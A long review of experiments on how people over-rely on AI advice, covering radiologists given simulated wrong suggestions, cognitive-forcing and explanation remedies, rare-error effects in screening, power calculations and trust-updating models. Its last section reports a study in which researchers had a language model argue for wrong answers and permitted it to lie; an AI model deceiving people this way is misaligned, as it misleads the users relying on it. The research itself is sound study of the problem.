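Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The experiments had about 309 participants on average, more than ten times as many as the 27 radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. Large samples can reveal small effects. But in 45% of the experiments the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and people who know little about a task have little basis for judging the AI's advice.

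Researchers also remove participants who don't seem to be trying. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This makes the data cleaner, but an employer can't discard inattentive users, who may be the ones who check the AI's advice least.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared two kinds of participant on the same task. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of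 the trials where it was wrong, and the public in about 18%. These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and practice scores, among other things. (The unadjusted rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower mainly because they are shares of all the trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.)

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. People can't be randomly assigned to be cadets, and the groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent over-reliance may have been sensible. The statistical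 model adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five images is a rough measure of skill.

Participants in a scenario study usually have nothing at stake except their pay, so researchers often add a bonus for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found bonuses in 52 of them. Researchers stated a purpose for the incentives in 36 papers, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. They discussed how incentives might have affected the results in only 12, and gave no information about incentives in 8. Most chose the amounts without explaining why.

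Some of these bonuses are tiny. In the food experiment, everyone earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches received another $3. The bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents per person recruited. Most participants can't expect to win, so the prize gives them little reason to spend an extra minute on a hard case.

In one of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted wrong advice less often in the 50-cent half. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which the amount at stake made no difference to lay people's trust in a model. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns what people did and the other how much they trusted the system. But the maze result does mean that a rate of over-reliance depends partly on the pay scheme, which few researchers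 examine.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists who read mammograms at work to rate 50 of them on the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to make the system seem credible. For the other 40, 12 suggestions were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as Sánchez reports it.

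| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist saw 12 images with a wrong suggestion. On average, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three of these images correctly, and very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. Even the very experienced group got more than half of them wrong. The three experience groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so they differed mainly in how well they resisted wrong suggestions.

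The table compares readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so the gap doesn't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. Right suggestions probably widened the gap by helping the radiologists. For example, if the inexperienced group would have rated 65% of the images correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points, not 60. Some of the radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without AI.

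The experiment on brain scans described earlier did include readings without AI, and the AI's false findings had no apparent effect on the very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also reports that moderately experienced readers judged 14 of 30 scans unremarkable with the AI's false findings and 18 of 30 without them. With only 30 readings per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not establish that enough experience gives full protection. The mammography results also give little support for that conclusion.

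Physicians trained in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when an AI's suggestions contained errors, according to a randomised trial reported by Sánchez. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of this training. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. One group could see the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

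The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the planted errors probably caused the difference. How they caused it is less clear, because doctors who ignored every bad suggestion could still score lower than doctors who had received good ones. Only a comparison with a group without AI could distinguish this loss of help from actual harm. The trial also included no untrained physicians. Sánchez concludes that training did not prevent the effect, but that the trial cannot show whether training reduced it.

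People may respond to advice from a human much as they do to advice from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. Wrong advice from a colleague could do similar harm, although an AI can repeat the same mistake for every doctor who uses it.

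An AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. This happened in an experiment that Sánchez reviews, which involved ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The same readers judged the same cases both ways, so this fall measures harm more directly than the gap in the mammography experiment does.

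The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, the readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. This suggests that they searched less thoroughly where there was no mark, rather than weighing the AI's opinion against their own and siding with the AI. If so, advice to question the AI's suggestions may not help much, because the AI makes no suggestion in those places. But the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the set.

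### Testing remedies

In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed several safeguards. Designers could show how probable each AI output is, users could learn how the system reasons, and hospitals could make sure users feel accountable for their decisions. Scenario studies are well suited to testing such ideas because researchers can randomly assign a remedy and compare people who had it with people who didn't. The results so far are mixed. Raees and Papangelis count 7 experiments in which a remedy improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which it made it worse and 6 with no clear effect.

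Researchers had hoped early on that adding explanations to the AI's advice would reduce over-reliance, but by 2021 it had done little. Buçinca and colleagues argued that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. They therefore tested *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the user has to think. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. After exclusions, the study had 199 participants.

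| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right choices. But people without AI got 49% of the same meals right, so people with forcing still did much worse than they probably would have alone. Across all meals, forcing made no real difference. People seem to have resisted bad advice better by also using good advice less. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when its advice was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of meals if they saw the explanation at once, and on about 67% with forcing.

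The remedy was also unpopular. The more people liked and trusted the AI's help, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mainly benefit people who enjoy effortful thinking. On their strictest measure, which required participants to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only this group, raising their success rate when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. When only the choice of ingredient to remove was counted, the other participants gained about as much.

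The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general more strongly than it supports any one kind. This matters for answering first, which made people more likely to accept wrong advice in a later study by Spillner and colleagues.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested another reason why AI explanations have had disappointing results. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

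Five maze experiments with 731 people tested this. The AI named an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

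The format of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers gave the route as a long written list of turns, people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

These explanations were unusually informative because the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Explanations of real systems seldom expose errors so consistently. Sánchez notes that many are approximations and can change when the image is slightly altered, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A radiologist may find nothing wrong with such an explanation even when the AI has misread the scan.

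Ventura and colleagues tested what users should learn about the classifier before using it. They showed 418 people, a representative sample of the UK public, its output for 15 skin lesions. Each display had a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions. One had no examples, and the others had examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest introduction also warned that rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. They also randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of lesions, on which the AI's performance varied.

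Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They did not diagnose the lesions, so the study measured attitudes, not reliance. The three ratings correlated at .87 to .93, which suggests that people hardly distinguished between them. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance.

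The warning about limitations had some effect on the ratings of individual predictions, mainly in comparison with the introduction without examples. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference. On average, the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust in the predictions, while the sets of lesions accounted for about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand.

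Part of that 31%, however, comes from how calibration was calculated. Suppose everyone gave a trust rating of 70% whatever they saw. Their ratings would match the AI's accuracy for a set in which it was right 70% of the time and be 20 points too high for a set in which it was right half the time, even though nobody had responded to its performance. The sets accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions for another 5%. The advantage of experience over instruction is therefore much less certain than it appears from the calibration figures.

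The study also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about whether experience can improve calibration, because the researchers could not get reliable estimates from their models of calibration over time and participants never learned which predictions were right.

### What an artificial experiment can prove

None of these sessions resembles a day at work, and their percentages don't apply to one. Whether this is a serious fault depends on the experiment's purpose.

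The mammography experiment is good evidence that a wrong AI suggestion can sway trained radiologists, even though the researchers had made up the AI and no patient was at risk. Anyone who believes that radiologists in real clinics are not swayed has to say what is different there. Perhaps radiologists take more care when the patients are real, which researchers can test.

To estimate the size of the effect in routine screening, researchers would also need to know how often radiologists meet suggestions that could mislead them:

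Extra errors per 1,000 images = 1,000 × (share of images where the AI is wrong and the radiologist would have been right) × (share of those images where the radiologist follows the AI)

In a scenario study, the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and observe how often people follow it. Suppose radiologists follow half of the AI's wrong suggestions on images they would have read correctly alone. If such suggestions appear on 20% of all images, the AI causes 100 extra errors per 1,000 images, compared with 5 if they appear on 1%. This calculation assumes that people follow wrong advice just as often when it is rare, and it leaves out the errors that the AI helps them avoid.

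The defence is stronger for experiments that demonstrate a problem than for those that test a remedy. One convincing experiment is enough to show that trained people can over-rely on AI advice. But a hospital choosing a remedy needs to know whether it will work there, and a remedy that helps with photographs of food may fail, or do harm, with another task.

Experiments that explain when a remedy works are more useful for this purpose, even if the task is as artificial as a maze. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a hospital should find out how much effort its staff need to check the AI's advice. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors with screening images but did not help them diagnose written cases in a trial with GPT-4. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching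 one. This is still a hypothesis, since the GPT-4 trial did not test it.

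## The same cases in the test room and at work: stakes and rare errors

Researchers can test whether radiologists take more care when the patients are real by having them read the same mammograms in a test room and at work. Two studies that did this seem to contradict each other. Both measured how well radiologists found cancer, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes. They are still relevant to trust calibration, because someone who checks an AI's output at work is also looking for something important but rare.

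### A hundred mammograms slipped into routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used 100 old mammograms, 50 showing cancer and 50 from women who still had no sign of it at least two years later. They gave each mammogram a fictitious name and identity number and, over nine months, added them to the routine screening work of a large academic hospital. Fourteen radiologists there had agreed to take part, and whoever was next in the workflow read the inserted case. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality, and none reported recognising one before that.

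Adding the cases slowly kept cancer rare. It normally appeared in about 0.3% of the hospital's screening mammograms, and the inserted cases raised this to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours. They knew this was a study, and half of the mammograms showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of the normal mammograms compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them and seven were found by all six.

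Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the *prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment from his laboratory in which people with no special training searched cluttered images for tools, which appeared in 2% or 50% of the images. When tools were rare, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. The same pattern appears among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and newly trained airport screeners. It occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

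When targets are rare, people seem to want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and to stop searching sooner. Wanting stronger evidence is often sensible, because an ambiguous shadow is much less likely to be cancer if 3 women in 1,000 have the disease than if half do. But missing a cancer is usually far worse than calling a healthy woman back, so wanting stronger evidence may be a poor habit in screening even if it suits everyday life.

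### A stricter threshold or poorer discrimination

Signal detection theory can help separate these two changes. Here a hit is a cancer that the radiologist reports, and a false alarm is a normal mammogram that the radiologist reports as abnormal. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the radiologists had kept their laboratory *d′* and changed only their criterion.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
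|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Clinic | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Only the criterion changes | 23% | 15% | 1.79 | +0.16 |

The higher criterion in the clinic means that radiologists required stronger signs of cancer before they reported anything. The lower *d′* suggests that they were also worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly. In a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent, the change in the criterion is too large to be due to chance, but the change in *d′* could be. The clinic results come from only 50 mammograms of each kind, each read once, so they don't rule out the figures in the last row.

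The remedy depends on the cause. If radiologists have only become stricter about what they report, a hospital can ask them to report more doubtful cases and accept more false alarms. That request will not help if they stop searching before they have looked at the cancer.

It is also uncertain how much of the change was due to rarity. Radiologists in the clinic believed the patients were real and read the mammograms as part of their ordinary workload, so these conditions changed along with the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not have separated these conditions from rarity. If they had added enough cancers to the clinic to reach even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once, and keeping cancer rare in the laboratory would have meant asking them to read thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists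 should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. That seems right, but fatigue and interruptions might explain some of it.

Experiments that change only the share of abnormal cases would settle this, but few have used trained readers. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) screened more than 11,000 abstracts for *Systematic review* and found three papers on the question. In one, six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs. Their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of cases with clots rose from 20% to 60%. The other two papers varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in accuracy. Readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare, which is the opposite of what a stricter threshold would suggest. The evidence that rarity alone affects experts is therefore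 weaker than the evidence that it affects untrained people.

The choice of cases probably made the gap larger. Some of the 50 cancer mammograms were taken one or two years before the diagnosis, and a radiologist had originally read them as normal. The normal mammograms may have been difficult too, since radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of them even in the clinic. The usual figure for American radiologists is about 9% (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017, *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*). A small change in the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious alters many more answers when cases are borderline than when they are obvious, so the gap of 18 percentage points should not be applied to all cancers.

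### Better in the clinic than in the laboratory

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) reached an apparently opposite result in *The "laboratory" effect*. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had read in the clinic months or years before. The set contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about whether to call each woman back with the original decisions in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

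One reason, according to *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, a commentary from the same research group, is that a laboratory can't duplicate decisions that affect a patient's care. Even an instruction such as aiming to call back 10% of women, it argues, may not produce the behaviour seen in the clinic. The commentary also says that other researchers should confirm the result before people generally accept it.

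A simpler possible explanation is that the radiologists had more information in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis there but not in the laboratory. An endoscopy study in Boone and colleagues' review suggests that information can matter a good deal. Two doctors did worse in the research setting than in the clinic, but the gap shrank when they received the patients' earlier information.

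Using old clinical decisions also creates a selection problem. Soh and colleagues gave ten expert readers sets of 200 mammograms that each had previously read at work. They aimed to include 10 cancers that the reader had found and 10 that the reader had missed, so the choice of cases fixed clinical sensitivity at 50% in a complete set. Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test, though not significantly, and specificity (the share of normal cases that readers judged normal) changed little. But missed cancers were heavily over-represented, so a second reading would probably have found more cancers wherever it took place. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by having radiologists read the inserted cases afresh in the clinic.

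The two main studies do not clearly conflict. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists' threshold changed in the clinic, which is compatible with Gur and colleagues' result because radiologists can become stricter without becoming better or worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. The studies do point in opposite directions on discrimination, but the fall in *d′* in one could be chance, and the better performance in the other could be due to the computer's help. Rarity alone can't explain why one group did worse in the clinic and the other did better, because abnormal cases were rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory in both studies.

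Even if average performance were the same in both settings, a test might not identify the people who do well at work. Miglioretti and colleagues compared the test scores of 83 radiologists with their own clinical records. Across all the test sets, the correlations were 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity. Sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, among about 110 mammograms predicted clinical sensitivity better, with a correlation of 0.46. In sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. The confidence interval around 0.46 is wide (0.16 to 0.69), but the pattern suggests that tests with rarer and subtler targets may better predict how individual staff perform at work.

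### From rare cancers to rare AI errors

The share of cancers in a set and the share of cases the AI gets wrong are different, but changing one can change the other. Suppose an AI marks 80% of cancers and wrongly marks 4% of mammograms from healthy women. The table compares a test set in which half of the women have cancer with ordinary screening, where 5 in 1,000 do.

| | 100 test cases | 10,000 women screened |
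|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 50 | 50 |
| Cancers the AI fails to mark | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy women the AI marks | 2 | 398 |
| Cases where the AI is wrong | 12% | 4% |
| Marks that are right | 95% | 9% |

The AI is the same in both columns, but its marks are nearly always right in the test set and nearly always wrong in screening. A radiologist who dismisses most marks would be under-relying on the AI in the test set but might be relying on it appropriately at work. The errors the radiologist has to catch also differ, since most are missed cancers in the test set and almost all are false marks in screening. A study can therefore use errors a real AI made and still give a misleading picture of how people will handle them at work.

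Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, varied the AI's accuracy. Online participants looked at images of ten shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T or all were L-like shapes with an off-centre bar. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it had supposedly identified as a T. In one experiment, with 208 participants after exclusions, the AI was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images, depending on the group. Participants knew the AI could be wrong but received no feedback.

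When the AI put a box around the wrong shape in an image with no T, participants could catch the error just by looking inside the box. Almost everyone caught these errors when the AI was right half the time. Participants caught significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time, although each person in that group saw only two such images. In a follow-up experiment with similar images, people who accepted a false box answered faster than those who rejected one, which suggests they had not checked it.

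People found it harder to notice a T that the AI had left unmarked. Every group answered correctly on fewer than 70% of these images. People working without AI had found about 74% of the Ts, though they came from a less carefully selected pool. In the follow-up, wrong answers on these images took about as long as right ones. Many people seem to have searched for the unmarked T without finding it, so a warning to pay attention might not have been enough.

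The follow-up had 587 participants. When most of the AI's errors were missed targets, people found fewer of those targets with a 90% accurate AI than with a 70% accurate one, but when most of its errors were false boxes, they caught more of the false boxes with the more accurate AI. When all the errors were of one type, the differences between accuracy levels could have been due to chance. Overall, the experiments support the idea that people check an accurate AI less, but the effect depends on which errors they see.

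People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were also related to how well they caught its errors. Among participants whose AI was right half of the time, those who estimated its accuracy correctly got 85% of the images with AI errors right, compared with 67% for those who overestimated it. Overestimating the AI may have made people careless, or people who missed its errors may have concluded that it made fewer of them.

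People can also catch a smaller share of an AI's errors yet let fewer through, if the AI is wrong less often. If an AI is wrong on 20% of cases and people catch 80% of its errors, errors get through on 4% of cases. If it is wrong on 1% of cases and people catch 40% of its errors, errors get through on 0.6% of cases. In Matzen and colleagues' experiment, too, people's overall accuracy rose as the AI improved. Whether people check too little therefore depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm the remaining errors do, as well as on the catch rate.

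### Why researchers include so many errors

If rare errors are what matter at work, researchers could simply make them rare in their experiments. The difficulty is the number of decisions they would need. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new display reduces over-reliance from 30% to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. The number of decisions with wrong advice that each group must make is approximately:

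*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Only decisions where the AI is wrong count towards the 290, so the total depends on its error rate. At 30%, the rate in Dratsch and colleagues' study (12 of 40 suggestions), each group needs about 970 decisions. At 1%, each group needs 29,000. The expert readers in Soh and colleagues' study typically read about 6,000 examinations a year, so 29,000 decisions would take one reader almost five years.

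These figures assume the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A radiologist who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely to accept the next. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong-advice decisions per person and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one person's decisions are. If each person makes 10 such decisions and *ρ* is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8.

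| AI error rate | Decisions per group, if independent | Decisions per group, with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 970 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 5,800 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 29,000 | 81,000 |

With clustering, each group needs about 81 people whatever the error rate. At a 30% error rate, each person makes about 33 decisions, which fit into one session, but at 1% that rises to 1,000.

The numbers of decisions in the table all double if users would have made half of the AI's mistakes without its advice, because those mistakes don't count as over-reliance. Few researchers can afford studies that large, and few radiologists would volunteer for them.

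### Which way the results are likely to be wrong

Frequent AI errors probably make people look more vigilant in an experiment than they are at work. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every few cases have good reason to keep checking, and they get more practice at recognizing errors. The prevalence effect and Matzen and colleagues' main results both suggest this. If nothing else differed, over-reliance rates from such sessions would underestimate the rate in a workplace where the AI is seldom wrong.

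The lack of consequences probably has the opposite effect, because some participants will check the AI's advice less than they would at work. The maze experiment in which higher pay reduced over-reliance supports this.

Higher stakes may also offset some of the effect of rarity. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had online participants search for several possible targets, some rarer than others, under a time limit. Participants earned points towards a £25 lottery. When the rare targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets were worth the same, but the prevalence effect did not disappear. Earlier experiments with rewards had produced conflicting results. The stakes in a £25 lottery are also far lower than in a patient's care, so the experiment can't show how much real responsibility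 would offset the effect.

Nobody yet knows whether high stakes or the rarity of errors has more influence on how people use AI advice. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed more cancers when the patients seemed real, which suggests that rarity can outweigh the stakes. But they were judging mammograms, not AI advice. A hospital that finds 30% over-reliance in a test session therefore shouldn't assume that the rate will be lower once its staff are responsible for real patients.

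## Whether users can find out that the AI is wrong

People who misjudge an AI's reliability can correct their mistake fairly easily if they get feedback on which advice was right. Without feedback, they have to judge the AI by other signs, mainly how often it agrees with them.

### Learning from successes and failures

A simple model treats the user's experience as a count. Let *a* be the number of times the AI has been right and *b* the number of times it has been wrong:

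Expected reliability = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Statisticians call this a Beta model, after the probability distribution that describes the user's uncertainty. The user adds 1 to *a* after each success and 1 to *b* after each failure. The starting values represent what the user expects before using the AI. Someone who starts with *a* = *b* = 2, as if they had already seen two successes and two failures, expects the AI to be right half the time. Nine successes and one failure raise that estimate to 11/14, or 0.79. If the user counts each failure three times (a weight chosen only for illustration), the result is 11/16, or 0.69.

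People with larger starting values learn more slowly. Someone who starts with *a* = *b* = 20 reaches only 0.58 after the same ten outcomes. The model assumes that the order of the outcomes makes no difference. This may be unrealistic, and Kahr and colleagues have tested whether the timing of errors matters.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how trust changes from one decision to the next. The 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, received advice from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the participant's own answers, and right advice raised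 it by 1.2 to 1.9.

Failures therefore had roughly three times the effect of successes. The difference that Yang and colleagues found doesn't prove that people give failures too much weight, because the Beta model predicts a similar difference even when it counts successes and failures equally. If the user's expected reliability is *m*, a failure changes it *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much as a success does. At an expected reliability of 0.75, a failure has three times the effect, because a success is mostly what the user expected. Participants' final trust ratings averaged 57, 74 and 82 when the aid was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, but these are only roughly comparable to expected reliability because a trust rating isn't a probability.

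Another of their results doesn't fit the model as well. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they didn't. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, so participants seem to have judged it partly by whether the mistake led them to give up the right answer.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten decisions in each task. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Beta model predicted. Experience also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy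 differed. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

The average of "half as far" was misleading. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not changed at all after feedback. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as the model predicted. Leaving out the unchanged estimates was bound to raise this figure, so the 95% does not prove that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention.

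People may learn from an outcome without changing the estimate they report. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and this belief carries as much weight as ten past outcomes. One more success should raise the estimate by less than 2 points, which the user may not bother to report. One failure should lower it by about 7 points. Participants changed their estimates more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected. But people who never changed an estimate had an average error of about 30 percentage points at both the start and end of a task. For everyone else, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21. Some people may therefore fail to learn even when they receive feedback after every decision.

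### Five conversations with an AI that may always be wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people receive no feedback. Participants in its four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The adviser was usually a large language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

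In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
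| 1 | AI | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The last conversation was about a question they had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Students were more likely to follow an AI that had always been right, but 61% still followed one that had been wrong all four times. When there are only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer, but few students seem to have done this.

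Without feedback, 128 students in the second experiment followed the AI about 90% of the time, no matter how often it had been right before.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. For the last conversation, they made persuasion harder by choosing the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students followed the AI that had been right before and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 97 students were in those two groups, so a real advantage of up to about 10 points for the AI that had been right is still possible.

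The 67% counts as over-reliance, and feedback seems to have made these students easier to mislead, because only 38% followed the same AI without it. But it is reasonable to trust an adviser that has been right four times in a row. Starting from *a* = *b* = 2, four successes raise its expected reliability to 0.75. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as about 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback revealed some of these mistakes, so the students also had reason to doubt themselves.

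Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint naming an answer, which they believed came from an AI. Far fewer students followed the hint than followed the AI in conversation. They were also more likely to follow the hint if earlier hints had been right, though this again depended on feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may have learned whether the source was usually right, rather than coming to trust it through conversation. The AI's arguments made it more persuasive whatever its record.

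The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. A good record helped the AI considerably but made little difference for the human advisers. One reason may be that the humans argued badly. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Feedback could confirm that such an adviser had been right without making their reasoning more convincing.

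The AI also had an advantage in the first conversation, before it had any record. It persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. In terms of the Beta model, people seem to have started with a much larger *a* than *b*. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that a good record raised trust further, and feedback affected trust mainly when it revealed mistakes.

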